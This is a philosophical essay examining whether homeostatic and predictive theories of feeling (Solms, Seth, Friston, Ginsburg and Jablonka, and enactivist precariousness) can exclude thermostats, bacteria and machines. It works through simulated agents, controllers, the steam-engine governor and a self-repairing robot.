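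In 2026, Grimbly and colleagues tested an agent that lives on a grid of 36 squares and has three needs, hunger, thirst and suffocation. Food and water each start at a maximum of five and fall by one at every step, and the agent dies if either reaches zero. Suffocation builds up while the agent is on a water square but cannot kill it. The readings of all three needs are unreliable, and making one more accurate makes the others less accurate.

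One version of the agent spread its accuracy evenly, so each reading was right 65 per cent of the time. A second version estimated which need was most urgent and made that reading 90 per cent accurate, which left the others at about 57 per cent. This version survived all 60 steps in 41 per cent of trials, compared with 20 per cent for the even version. A third version, which gave the extra accuracy to the *least* urgent need, did worse than the even one. A planner with an exact model of how the world worked survived in about 66 per cent of trials.

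Ranking needs is therefore useful to an agent that cannot monitor all of them well, but how useful depends on the surroundings. On the easier grids, an agent that always attended to hunger did just as well as one that ranked its needs. Where the more urgent need alternated between hunger and thirst, ranking raised survival by 23.5 percentage points.

The researchers wrote a simple rule by hand to rank the needs. The program expresses each need as a fraction, from 0 when the body's supply is full to 1 when it is empty, and picks the largest. This compares hunger with thirst on a common scale, which Solms's argument allows as long as the program does not add them together. The researchers also switched off the part of the planning score that rewards an agent for finding out more about its situation, although Solms and colleagues say that uncertainty's main role in their design is to drive this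 search for information.

Neither paper tested place preference. In the closest experiment, food could turn to poison as the agent stepped on it. At the lowest rate of poisoning, the agent that ranked its needs survived in 56 per cent of trials, and the version that treated them evenly survived in 22 per cent. At the highest rate, the figures were 8 and 4 per cent. Grimbly and colleagues measured survival, not whether the agents kept returning to a place that only seemed to feed them. They do not claim that their agent feels anything, and they describe its "attention" as a computational abstraction.

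### Many signals, one swimming decision

A bacterium also faces several conditions and has very few ways of acting. *E. coli* swims towards higher concentrations of food, but towards intermediate temperatures and levels of acidity. *Behaviors and Strategies of Bacterial Navigation in Chemical and Nonchemical Gradients* explains that one signalling system controls all of these responses. Temperature and acidity alter the shape of the cell's receptors, much as an attractant does, and so change the activity of the protein CheA. *Mechanism of bidirectional thermotaxis in Escherichia coli* likewise traces the responses to heat and to chemicals to the same pathway. The cell responds to any mixture of these signals by changing how often it tumbles.

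The signals can also conflict. *Collective responses of bacteria to a local source of conflicting effectors* describes experiments in which researchers put a thin tube containing both an attractant and a repellent among *E. coli*. More cells entered the tube than when it held only the repellent, so the attraction partly offset the repulsion.

This pathway falls short of what Solms requires, even though several needs seem to compete for one action. It merges all the signals into the activity of one protein, so a little more attractant can cancel a little more repellent. Solms's argument rules out this kind of "total need". Guard cells in a leaf also merge their signals, so they fail for the same reason. Solms can therefore exclude both cases on grounds his theory already supplies, which he could not do with a requirement for complexity.

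The exclusion is less certain for the bacterium as a whole. If real bacteria can switch between following their receptors and following their metabolism, as Egbert's simulated cells did, they set priorities according to context. Solms could still say that a bacterium does not estimate its needs under uncertainty, but whether that is true depends on which chemical processes count as estimating.

### A controller for a classroom

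An ordinary machine could meet the condition more fully than a bacterium does. For example, a controller might keep the temperature, carbon dioxide and humidity of a classroom within limits. It has one ventilation unit, which can heat the air, dry it or bring in outside air, but only one at a time. The sensors are unreliable, so the controller keeps an estimate of each variable and of how wrong that estimate might be.

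Early on a cold, wet morning, the room is at 17 °C and the controller heats it. At nine o'clock thirty pupils arrive. The controller predicts that carbon dioxide will pass its limit within minutes, so it brings in outside air, even though this cools the room and makes it damper. Meanwhile, it checks the carbon dioxide sensor more often than the others. When the pupils leave, warmth becomes the priority again. If someone leaves a window open and heating stops working as usual, the controller assigns less confidence to its plan and tries another.

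The three variables cannot be summed into a single total, since warm air does not make up for stale air. Their order of priority depends on context, the ventilation unit can serve only one at a time, and the controller's estimates of all three are uncertain. The controller also has a Markov blanket of the kind Solms and colleagues describe, because its only inputs are readings and its only outputs are commands.

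A controller that learns from its readings could even develop a false preference. Suppose one fan setting blows fresh air straight onto the carbon dioxide sensor. The reading drops whenever the controller uses that setting, but the pupils still breathe stale air. The controller would come to favour the setting, much as the zebrafish favour the place where they received cocaine, but hardly anyone would conclude that the controller enjoys it.

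### What could Solms add?

Solms's best reply is that these are not the classroom controller's own needs. Stale air is bad for the pupils, but the controller would run just as well in an empty, freezing room. This excludes the controller for a reason that fits his theory, since he thinks feeling serves the survival of the system that has it.

But an engineer could move the controller to a server room, where it has to protect the computer it runs on from heat, damp and loss of power. In the PRISM interview, Solms lists power supply, a viable temperature range and physical damage among the things that would be *actual* needs of a machine. By that standard, the new controller has needs of its own. It arguably has a better claim to them than his team's agent, whose hunger is a number in a simulation, and whose early version kept what it had learned after each "death". (Whether simulated survival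 is survival at all is a question about precariousness.)

Solms could also require the system to adjust its *precision*, the weight it gives to each signal according to how reliable the signal seems. In 2019 he said it is easy to imagine an organism or machine with its precision set so that all its responses are automatic, and he did not think such a system would feel. This requirement would exclude a controller with fixed margins of error. But engineers can make a controller revise those margins as it runs. The agent that Grimbly and colleagues built only switches between two levels of precision by a rule they wrote. The requirement excludes their agent if following such a rule counts as automatic, and lets in the server-room controller if it does not.

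He might instead place feeling in the bottleneck, where many processes compete and one wins. But that kind of competition isn't specific to bodily needs. Blum and Blum (2024), in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, describe a model in which about 17 million processors compete to put one piece of information on a "stage", from which all the others receive it. The winning information can be a forgotten name. If winning such a competition makes information conscious, a system could be conscious without regulating anything, and homeostasis would at most explain why some experiences are good or bad.

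Requiring more than three needs would not help either, unless Solms could explain what the fourth one adds.

His theory therefore implies that some machines feel, if its conditions are sufficient for feeling and a simulated need counts as a need. The agent on 36 squares has several distinct needs, reads them unreliably, changes their order of priority and can take only one action at a time. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions another design of this general kind, in which a separate sub-agent learns to meet each need and the sub-agents compete to decide what to do. Solms and colleagues also give a weaker requirement, that a disturbed agent must infer its own condition. Even a thermostat that filters the noise from its one sensor might meet it.

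Ranking needs excludes the original thermostat and probably the bacterium, but it still includes a short program that picks the largest of three fractions. A functionalist may be happy to accept this, but someone who raised the thermostat as an objection has as much reason to object to the program.

### Unlimited associative learning

Ginsburg and Jablonka look for open-ended learning, a much more demanding kind of integration that they call *unlimited associative learning*. An animal with this ability can learn the value of a new combination of sights, sounds or actions, then build on what it has learned to learn something else. A rat might learn that a tone and a light together mean food although neither does alone, even if the food comes after a delay. It might then learn that a certain smell predicts the tone and the light. If the food later makes it ill, the rat can revise the value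 of the whole chain. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* describes the number of possible associations as practically limitless.

Ginsburg and Jablonka arrived at this ability by a method borrowed from the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti. According to *Consciousness*, a later restatement of their theory, Gánti listed capacities that most scientists would accept as jointly sufficient for life, such as metabolism, growth and the maintenance of a boundary. He then looked for one observable sign that all of them were present, and chose a form of heredity that allows endless variation. Ginsburg and Jablonka did the same for consciousness. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* gives their list:

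- combining features into a whole while still telling them apart
- making information available throughout the system
- holding information over time
- changing the value given to things
- attending selectively
- mapping the body and the world
- acting voluntarily towards goals
- distinguishing self from other

In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020) call unlimited associative learning a *transition marker*, a sign that evolution has completed the change from non-conscious to conscious life. They find it in most vertebrates, in some arthropods such as honeybees, and in octopuses and their relatives, and think it first evolved in the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago.

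The marker excludes the usual cases. Thermostats learn nothing, and there is no convincing evidence that bacteria learn associations. Peas have shown at most a simple association. The immune system comes closer, because it can learn to recognize almost any molecule and remember it for decades, but it does not learn that one molecule predicts another or build chains of such predictions. The classroom controller also fails, because it could not learn that the school bell predicts more carbon dioxide unless an engineer had programmed it to detect bells.

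However, Ginsburg and Jablonka's marker has a serious limitation as an answer to the overgeneration objection. It can indicate sentience, but its absence does not rule sentience out, since an animal with only simple learning might still feel pain. A theorist who wants to exclude bacteria needs a condition that feeling requires, which the marker does not provide.

The marker could also produce false positives. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's 2019 book, points out that people can learn a surprising amount, including what to fear, from stimuli they do not consciously perceive. Ginsburg and Jablonka accept this, which is why they look for open-ended learning. If experiments showed that people could also do open-ended learning from such stimuli, the marker would lose most of its value.

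The marker does not settle whether a machine feels. It works in animals only if evolution could not have produced such flexible learning without the whole list of capacities. Engineers can use methods that evolution did not, so a program might learn in an open-ended way with only some of those capacities. Gánti's marker has the same limitation. Text that a computer copies with random errors can vary endlessly, but it has no metabolism and nobody thinks it is alive. A program that passed Ginsburg and Jablonka's test would still have to be checked for each capacity on the list, and those who doubt that the list is sufficient for feeling in animals would doubt it for the program too.

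## Prediction as the restriction

Anil Seth's theory suggests another restriction, that a system feels only if it predicts the state of its own body and acts on the prediction. An ordinary thermostat switches the heating on only after the room gets cold, so it does not seem to predict anything. But theorists can describe almost any successful regulator as having a model of its surroundings, and engineers already make thermostats that act on predictions.

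### Inferring the state of the body

Seth holds that the brain uses a model of the body to predict the signals from the heart, gut and other organs, and compares these predictions with the signals that arrive. The difference is called the *prediction error*, and the process is called *interoceptive inference*. *Disorder at the Synapse*, a review of theories of depression, explains that the brain can reduce the error by revising its beliefs or by acting to make the signals match the prediction.

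Suppose the brain expects a core temperature of 37 °C and signals from the body indicate 38 °C. If the brain treats its expectation as three times as reliable as the signals, its revised estimate is the weighted average, (3 × 37 + 38) / 4 = 37.25 °C. Alternatively, the brain can make the person sweat until the signals indicate 37 °C. An animal that only revised its estimates would track its overheating accurately but do nothing to stop it, and would die. The brain therefore has to hold some expectations firmly and change the body to fit them. *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers* (Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy, 2020) suggests that the brain holds expectations about core temperature and blood acidity more firmly than expectations about heart rate.

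An expectation held in this way works as a set point, and the brain can change it in advance. Before a race, for example, the brain may start to expect a fast heartbeat. The resting rate then counts as an error, and the reflex that controls the heart corrects it by speeding the heart up. Seth and Friston (2016), in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, describe such reflexes as "enslaved" by predictions from higher in the brain.

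On Seth's account, a feeling is the content of the brain's inference about the body, which may differ from the body's actual state. This helps explain some cases that are difficult for other homeostatic theories to explain. Drinking relieves thirst before the water reaches the blood, perhaps because the brain already predicts that the blood will recover. The worker in a tank of nitrogen feels well because the brain infers from normal carbon dioxide that the body is getting enough air. A person can feel pain in a missing foot if the brain's model still includes the foot.

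Blood pressure is a harder case for the account, because the brain monitors it and adjusts it in advance without the person feeling it. *Increasing Our Insular World View* reports a hypothesis from Seth and colleagues that feelings depend on predictions integrated across several levels of the nervous system, and that the front of the insula is a natural place to compare those predictions with incoming signals. That might explain why a single reflex is not felt. But the patient who lost the insula on both sides still felt hunger and pain, so the comparison cannot depend on the insula alone.

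Prediction error is also not good or bad in itself, since a person can be pleasantly surprised by the state of their body. *The role of interoceptive inference in theory of mind* cites a proposal that valence corresponds to how fast *free energy* is changing. In simple cases, free energy is prediction error weighted by reliability, so falling error would feel good and rising error would feel bad. Solms says something similar about uncertainty. The proposal fits relief well, but error also rises and falls in a heating controller.

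### Barrett and the body's budget

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett puts more weight on allostasis. In her view, the brain's main job is to manage the body's budget of water, salt, glucose and other resources, and to meet needs before they become urgent. Affect is a rough summary of the state of that budget, which a person feels as pleasant or unpleasant and as calm or agitated. Emotions such as fear are more elaborate, and *Exploring the autism and functional neurological disorder association* describes them, on her theory, as conceptual constructions. A person might experience the same churning stomach as hunger in a bakery and as dread in a hospital waiting room.

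If feeling requires allostasis, a thermostat that only corrects errors after they occur does not feel. But much allostasis is unfelt, like the rise in cortisol before waking. Corcoran and colleagues mention the horse's winter coat, which starts to grow as the days shorten, without the horse deciding to prepare for winter. Barrett can reply that affect summarizes the body's whole budget and need not include every item, but then anticipation alone does not make a process felt.

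### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." Seth's *Inference to the Best Prediction* draws on this work to argue that the best predictions are those that enable control. But if the title were true, and if having a model were enough for prediction, the restriction would exclude no good regulator.

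Conant and Ashby count a regulator as optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. For example, a controller might always keep a building at 20 °C by heating it in cold weather, cooling it in hot weather and doing nothing in mild weather. Each kind of weather has its own response, so anyone who knows the response can work out the weather. The controller is a "model" of the weather in the sense that its responses form a simplified copy of it. Under the theorem, according to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the simplest optimal regulator must be such a model.

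The theorem's conclusion holds only for the simplest optimal regulator. Suppose a building has a gas heater and an electric heater that warm it equally well, and in cold weather the controller picks one at random. The controller still keeps the building at exactly 20 °C, but the weather no longer determines which heater it uses, so it is a good regulator without being a model in the theorem's sense. The theorem also counts a controller as optimal if it always keeps the building at 5 °C, because that outcome is perfectly predictable. It assumes that the regulator has complete knowledge of the system, which no animal has of its body. Finally, a controller can be a model in the theorem's sense by matching the current weather, without predicting future weather.

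Even so, a regulator can have something like a model without being designed to have one. The heater with integral control has no outdoor thermometer, but once the room is steady at 20 °C, anyone who knows the heater's running total can calculate the outside temperature by subtracting half that total from 20.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that does cover every good regulator, by changing what counts as a model. An observer first chooses a *good set*, the conditions that the regulator is supposed to maintain. The regulator is good if there is a group of combined states of the regulator and its surroundings, all within the good set, that the two never leave once they start in it. The observer can then attribute a belief to the regulator in each of its states: that the surroundings are in one of the states that the group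 pairs with that regulator state.

A thermostat makes this easier to follow. Suppose the room warms by 1 °C per step when the heater is on and cools by 1 °C when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 21 °C and on at 19 °C. Once it is running, the heater and the room go round the same four combined states:

| Step | Heater | Room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | 19 °C |
| 2 | on | 20 °C |
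| 3 | off | 21 °C |
| 4 | off | 20 °C |

The thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 °C when the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 °C when it is off. A reading of 21 °C rules out the first belief and switches the thermostat to the second, as it should. These two beliefs are attributed by proof, whereas McCarthy credited his thermostat with three on looser grounds.

Virgo and colleagues note that the observer chooses the good set and decides what to treat as the regulator, so the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the thermostat. They also apply the theorem to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, and they call such a model trivial. They put a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, at the other extreme. Most regulators fall in between.

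The theorem applies equally to systems that regulate themselves, but the model is always of the regulator's surroundings. If an observer draws the boundary around a whole animal, the theorem implies that the animal models the world outside it. The theorem implies a model of the body only if the observer draws the boundary around the brain, so that the body counts as surroundings. A theorist who requires a system to model its own body must therefore justify that boundary separately.

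### The steam-engine governor

James Watt's centrifugal governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two heavy balls hanging from it on arms. As the spindle speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage from the arms starts to close the steam valve. The engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens again, until the speed settles. In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that a system can regulate well without representing or computing anything.

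Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, show that active inference describes the governor too. They treat the angle of the arms, θ, as what the governor observes, and μ as its estimate of that angle. Its model says that the arms tend to return to a certain angle, θ*. When the estimate is steady, free energy is, apart from a constant:

F = ½ [π(θ − μ)² + λα²(μ − θ*)²]

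Here π is the reliability of the observation, λ is the reliability of the model, and α is how quickly the model expects the arms to return to θ*. "Perception" lowers F by changing μ, and "action" lowers it by changing θ. Baltieri and colleagues then make α very large. The second term now dominates, so μ moves almost at once to θ* and stays there. What remains is a rule for action:

rate of change of action = −kπ(θ − θ*)

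With suitable constants, this is the equation engineers already use for the engine's speed near its steady state. The governor's prediction is the set point, and its prediction error is the ordinary error of a feedback controller.

To make the equations match, Baltieri and colleagues also have to set π equal to a constant divided by the flywheel's moment of inertia, a measure of how hard the wheel is to speed up or slow down. A heavier flywheel would then give the governor less confidence in its senses. Nobody could find that confidence by taking the governor apart, and Baltieri and colleagues say that looking for the model inside it would be a category mistake. They add that one could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its surroundings.

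*As One and Many* states the *free energy principle*, the general claim that any system with a stable boundary can be described as minimizing free energy. If fitting this description were enough for feeling, the restriction would exclude hardly anything. It would be worse than premise 1 of the overgeneration objection, because it would admit things that do not regulate themselves.

### Bacteria and thermostats that anticipate

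Other regulators anticipate events in a more ordinary sense. When a mammal swallows *E. coli*, the bacterium first gets warmer and then runs short of oxygen. Ilias Tagkopoulos, Yir-Chung Liu and Saeed Tavazoie reported in 2008 that warming changes the activity of many of its genes much as losing oxygen does, so the bacterium starts preparing for the gut while it still has oxygen. When the researchers bred the bacteria in conditions where warmth came with *more* oxygen, the link between the two responses weakened. This suggests the link is an adaptation to the usual order of events, not just a side effect of heat.

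This counts as allostasis, but each bacterium inherits the link rather than learning it. The bacterium responds in a way that suits future conditions without working out what they will be.

A thermostat that learns a household's habits does more of the work itself. Suppose it has recorded that the family gets up at 7 o'clock and wants the house at 20 °C. From past mornings it has also estimated that the heater warms the house by 4 °C per hour, and that the house loses a tenth of the difference between indoors and outdoors every hour. With the heater on, the house would eventually level off at 40 °C above the outside temperature. The time needed to warm it from 16 to 20 °C, in hours, is:

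10 × ln[(T_out + 40 − 16) / (T_out + 40 − 20)]

If it is 0 °C outside, this comes to 109 minutes, so the thermostat turns the heating on at 5.11. If it is 10 °C outside, it comes to 75 minutes, and the heating goes on at 5.45. A more elaborate version could use its model to predict the temperature and fuel use for several starting times, then choose the best. Engineers call this model predictive control, and nobody supposes that a thermostat using it feels dread when it predicts a cold kitchen.

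Seth could point out that the thermostat predicts the state of a house, not its own. But many electric cars do predict their own state. A cold battery charges slowly, so a car may start warming its battery on the way to a fast charger. Its navigation system estimates how much charge each possible route would leave and recommends one that won't empty the battery. *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (2024) describes a simulated agent that does the same kind of thing with an artificial physiology in a changing environment.

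### Being a model and having one

Seth does not think that every regulator predicts in the relevant sense. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, say that a governor is better described, from an observer's point of view, as *being* a model of its surroundings than as *having* one. A brain that uses a model to predict its sensory signals does have one. They suggest that this difference may bear on imagination, voluntary action and perhaps whether a perception is conscious.

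They also argue that we are justified in saying that a system has a model if this leads us to new predictions about it that we can check. The learning thermostat passes this test. If builders insulate the loft while the family is on holiday, we can predict that the heating will come on too early for the first few mornings after they return, because the thermostat's estimate of heat loss is out of date. A person who knew only that the thermostat kept the house warm would have no reason to expect this.

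The test works less well as a boundary. The integral heater calculates nothing about the weather, but if someone changed its running total from 40 to 60 on a mild night, it would overheat the room until the total came down. The total corresponds to the outside temperature, and the heater uses it. Even in the governor, the angle of the arms corresponds to the engine's speed and controls the valve. Seth and colleagues accept that the difference between being and having a model comes in degrees. So requiring a system to *have* a model gives a good reason to dismiss the doorstop, but it does not specify how much of a model feeling needs. The learning thermostat has more of one than the other household devices.

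### Looking into the future

Unlike the governor, the learning thermostat can use its model without waiting for events. At midnight it can work out how warm the house would be at 7 if it started heating at 5. The neuroscientist Karl Friston, who developed the free energy principle, treats this ability as the mark of consciousness. His principle implies that all living things perform inference, so he needs something else to distinguish a person from a virus. *Am I Self-Conscious?* (Friston, 2018) proposes *temporal thickness*, which means having a model of the future that includes the consequences of one's own possible actions. On this account, a conscious creature simulates several futures and selects the action whose outcome would surprise it least, where being cold, hungry or dead counts as surprising. Friston does not regard evolution as conscious, because it selects among creatures rather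 than among simulated actions.

*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) draws a similar line for autonomy, but doesn't claim that it marks where feeling begins. Kirchhoff and colleagues imagine two pendulum clocks hanging from one beam. The beam's small movements bring the clocks into step, so each clock's motion carries information about the other's. They call this *mere active inference*, because neither clock can do anything about its situation. *Adaptive active inference* requires a system to choose among actions by their expected results. The pendulums would qualify if they could jump from beam to beam looking for one with another clock on it.

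Corcoran and colleagues draw finer distinctions. At the bottom they put a simplified version of *E. coli*, which keeps swimming straight if its prediction error has just fallen and tumbles if it has risen. Above it are creatures that can prepare for slow patterns such as day and night, because their models track them, but cannot compare alternatives. Only creatures at the top can compare what would happen if they acted differently. A hungry person, for example, may put up with hunger for longer to cook at home instead of buying fast food, because the result will be better. Corcoran and colleagues propose this ability to compare alternatives as a criterion for *cognition*, and note that perception and learning in their sense can be unconscious.

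A system seems either to compare possible actions or not to, but theorists disagree about whether bacteria do. Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that all biological systems, including bacteria, must have models with temporal depth because they have to keep their internal variables within bounds. Corcoran and colleagues describe a simplified bacterium that lacks such depth. They disagree partly because an inherited habit can look like a comparison. In Kirchhoff and colleagues' example, a creature that cannot swim keeps away from a riverbank because its more adventurous relatives drowned. It would avoid the river just as well without considering what falling in would be like.

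If comparing actions is the boundary, it is a low one, because the thermostat that chooses between two starting times crosses it. Requiring a model of a certain depth would make the difference a matter of degree. Friston thinks that this depth grows and shrinks in people as they wake and sleep, and that they lose consciousness when their models become as shallow as a virus's. As evidence, he says that unconscious people respond only by reflex. The connection is reasonable in people, though anaesthesia disrupts much more than planning, but it does not show how deep a model must be for feeling to start. A high threshold would also risk excluding newborn babies, who show every sign of feeling pain but little sign of comparing plans.

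Friston's reason for connecting depth with consciousness is not very strong either. He says that systems with deep models have beliefs about what it is like to act. But to choose, they need only beliefs about what will happen if they act. The electric car's estimate that one route will leave it with 4 per cent of its charge is such a belief in his technical sense, in which a belief is only a probability distribution. It does not follow that arriving with 4 per cent would be like anything for the car.

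### What prediction decides about machines

Requiring prediction excludes the ordinary thermostat if the system has to use its model to compare future actions. It probably also excludes plants and the immune system, and bacteria on the stricter reading. But it admits machines such as the car, which predicts its own internal state, compares its options and warms its battery in advance. Solms's agent does much the same for its simulated needs. Requiring better predictions would not exclude these machines, because accurate prediction is one of the things computers do best.

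Seth nevertheless doubts that computers could be conscious, so his doubts must rest on something other than prediction. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, which he co-wrote, sorts theories by the level of description they take to matter for consciousness, such as a system's computations or its organization as an organism. Its illustrative estimates for present language models run from below 1 per cent to about 80 per cent, depending partly on which level one favours. A theorist who thinks prediction matters as a computation has to accept a program that performs it. The program can be rejected if prediction matters only as part of how an organism keeps itself going, but the reason for rejecting it is then that it is not an organism.

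Seth takes the second course, appealing to metabolism and life. But Solms and colleagues say he accepts that robots with non-biological homeostasis would be "artificially alive" and have "real artificial consciousness", even though they would lack autopoiesis. If they report him correctly, his view rules out consciousness in computers as they are now built but allows it in a machine with a body that it has to keep intact.

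## Precariousness as the restriction

Regulation might matter to a system only if the system would fall apart without it. Enactivists call this condition precariousness. It gives a homeostatic theorist a reason to treat a bacterium differently from a heating controller described by the same equation. It may also exclude the electric car, even though the car meets the prediction requirement.

### How a cell holds itself together

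The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined autopoiesis by two conditions. As Thompson explains them, a network of processes must keep regenerating itself, and in doing so it must mark itself off as a distinct thing in space. In a cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, which keeps the reacting molecules together and controls what enters. Without the membrane, the reactions would soon stop.

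This circle is an example of *operational closure*, in which every process in a system enables another and depends on another within the same system. The cell still takes in food and gives off waste. It is also *precarious*, because its processes would run down without the activity of the whole, even if the physical surroundings stayed the same. Membrane molecules in a dish as warm and salty as the cell would still break down, and nothing there would replace them.

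A very simple model shows how the two conditions work together:

dC/dt = pM − 0.1C

dM/dt = pC − 0.1M

Here C is the amount of reaction machinery and M the amount of membrane, both as fractions of their normal amounts, and time is in hours. Each breaks down at a rate of 10 per cent per hour, and the production of each depends on the other. The better the surroundings supply the cell, the higher p is. At p = 0.1, production balances breakdown, so C and M stay at 1. If production stops, both fall to half in 6.9 hours. If the cell bursts at that point, one half is its viability boundary, the limit beyond which it can no longer hold itself together.

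If the cell drifts somewhere with half the supply, p falls to 0.05 and the cell reaches the boundary after 13.9 hours. A cell that only produces itself does nothing about this. In 2005 the enactivist Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore proposed adding a condition, *adaptivity*, the ability of a system to regulate its states according to whether they bring it nearer to its viability boundary. An adaptive cell might start swimming when C and M had fallen to 0.9, after about two hours, which would leave it nearly twelve to find food. It would respond to one place as worse than another while it could still survive in both.

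### The thermostat switched off

A cell breaks down when it stops working, but a thermostat switched off in April still works in October. Use gradually wears the thermostat out. It does take part in a loop, because its metal strip turns on the heater and the heater's warmth bends the strip back. But the strip does not need the heating in order to exist, and sunlight through a window would bend it just as well.

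Requiring precariousness also excludes more sophisticated machines. The server-room controller protects its own computer from heat and damp, and the electric car predicts its own charge, but either would normally still be intact after a week switched off.

The condition also has a rationale independent of these cases. A thermostat would work equally well set to 12 °C, and the setting would matter only to the people in the house. But nobody chooses the point at which a cell bursts. Precariousness therefore explains how a state can be bad for a system without anyone outside it deciding so. It does not explain why the state should *feel* bad, which is the gap Thompson found in the enactive argument.

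Bacteria and plants also meet the precariousness condition. They make their own parts, fall apart if they stop, and respond to shortages before the shortages kill them. Precariousness therefore answers only half of the overgeneration objection. A theorist who relies on it must either accept that bacteria and plants feel or add another condition. Some enactivists add one. Oest reports that Tom Froese and Di Paolo hold that even cognition requires a nervous system and that sense-making is not enough for it. If feeling requires cognition, this excludes bacteria and plants, but because they lack a nervous system rather than because of precariousness.

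### Vesicles, viruses and flames

Chemists can make tiny bubbles, called vesicles, whose membranes help produce more of the same membrane. Thompson describes them as self-producing and operationally closed, but they have no network of reactions inside and do not regulate themselves in response to their surroundings. Researchers concluded from such cases that autopoiesis is not sufficient for life. The vesicles also show why a theorist needs adaptivity, since a vesicle does not change its behavior when it is running out of raw material.

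A virus outside a cell fails the precariousness requirement for the same reason as the thermostat. It is inactive, so nothing it does keeps it intact. Inside a cell it multiplies, but the cell's machinery makes the copies.

A candle flame is more precarious than either. Its heat melts and vaporizes the wax, the burning vapour produces more heat, and the rising hot air draws in oxygen. Each process depends on the others, and the flame goes out within moments if one stops. But the flame is not adaptive, because it does nothing to get more wax when it is dying. A wildfire also fails on adaptivity, even though it spreads towards dry brush and away from wet ground, because it spreads wherever things will burn, whether it is raging or nearly out. In the model of metabolism-driven bacteria, by contrast, a cell travels more when it is running short of resources.

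The pilot light in many older gas boilers is a harder case. Its flame heats a sensor that generates a weak electric current, which holds open the valve that supplies the flame with gas. If a draught blows the flame out, the sensor cools, the valve closes, and the loop cannot restart until someone relights it. The flame, the current and the open valve sustain one another, so the loop is operationally closed and precarious. An engineer could make it adaptive by adding a control, powered by the same current, that supplies more gas when the flame weakens.

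Hardly anyone would say that this boiler feels its flame weakening. An enactivist can exclude it by pointing out that the metal valve and the sensor last without the flame. But this makes the condition stricter, because a system must now produce and maintain its own material parts as well as have processes that keep one another going.

### A robot held together by magnets

A robot vacuum cleaner that fails to reach its charger stops but is undamaged. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) imagines a solar-powered robot that falls apart without power, because electromagnets hold its modules together. It moves towards light when its charge is low. When a part fails, it orders a replacement, checks that the new part is compatible and installs it. It has three processors, so it can eject a faulty one and run on the others until a new one arrives. It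 also monitors its plastic shell for cracks.

The obvious objection is that the robot doesn't make its parts. Schwitzgebel replies that people also depend on vitamins and amino acids that their bodies cannot make, and sometimes order them online. He adds that the robot could assemble a leg from three pieces. He answers the objection that organisms renew themselves continuously by suggesting that the robot be put in an acidic environment, where it would have to keep recoating its shell with lacquer.

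These replies show that the difference is one of degree, but it is a very large one. A person who eats an amino acid builds it into thousands of different proteins, including the enzymes that do the building. The robot joins finished pieces, and a factory makes the processors that control the joining. Schwitzgebel's claim that the concept of autopoiesis does not require biological material is better supported, because Maturana and Varela wrote that a system's organization does not specify the properties of its components.

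Suppose an engineer uses bolts instead of magnets to hold the robot together, so that it stays in one piece when its power fails. It still seeks light, runs the same program and replaces the same parts. If a low charge felt bad because the robot was precarious, the bolts could remove that feeling without changing anything the robot did while it was running. An enactivist could answer that the magnets were never enough to make the robot precarious, because its modules would lie undamaged on the floor and someone could put them back together. That is a good answer, but it again depends on the robot not making and renewing its own parts.

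### Does more precariousness mean more feeling?

Some systems would collapse sooner than others, and some produce more of their own parts. If precariousness comes in degrees, a theorist must say how to measure it and whether more of it brings more feeling.

Precariousness could be measured by how long a system would last if it stopped acting. A drone hovering at five metres hits the ground about one second after its motors stop. A shrew can starve within hours, while a crocodile can go without food for months. By this measure, the drone is the most precarious of the three. The shrew is more precarious than the crocodile, but nobody has suggested that it feels more because it starves sooner. Some seeds can last for centuries with almost no activity, so a plant may be hardly precarious until it germinates.

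Another measure is the share of its own parts that a system produces. This would exclude the drone, but it would oddly rank bacteria and plants above humans in how much they feel. *E. coli* can make all twenty standard amino acids from sugar and simple salts, and plants make theirs from carbon dioxide, water and minerals, while humans have to get nine of them from food.

Counting the ways a system can fail gives a better result in that a person has more of them than a bacterium, but an airliner also has many. The count also depends on how we divide up failures, since overheating and freezing could count as two ways to fail or as one failure of temperature control. Having a spare kidney removes one way of dying but doesn't make a person feel less.

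People's feelings do not follow the danger they are in, either. The worker in the tank of nitrogen is close to death and feels fine, while someone having a nightmare safe in bed may be terrified. An enactivist can reasonably reply that precariousness explains why a creature can feel at all, and that its nervous system determines what it feels at a given moment. If so, we shouldn't expect more precarious creatures to feel more. But the enactivist still has to say how precarious a creature must be to feel anything.

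### Seth's biological naturalism

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) argues that only living systems can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He calls this view *biological naturalism* and distinguishes it from biopsychism.

Seth begins with his theory that feelings are predictions that help to keep the body alive. He then argues that each neuron, like the body as a whole, has to maintain itself, and that some of its apparently spontaneous firing may prevent harmful chemicals from building up. Engineers deliberately separate a computer's software from its hardware. Seth thinks that a brain has no such clean division between what it does and what it is made of, so we cannot assume that another material could do what matters for consciousness.

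This is a good reason to doubt that copying a brain's computations would be enough for feeling, but a weaker reason to think that feeling depends on self-maintenance. Heart muscle cells also maintain themselves, and their beating is closely linked to their metabolism, but a mechanical pump can circulate blood without them. Seth could reply that we know what a pump has to do, but not what a system has to do to produce feeling. The question remains open, and Seth says that his case is not watertight.

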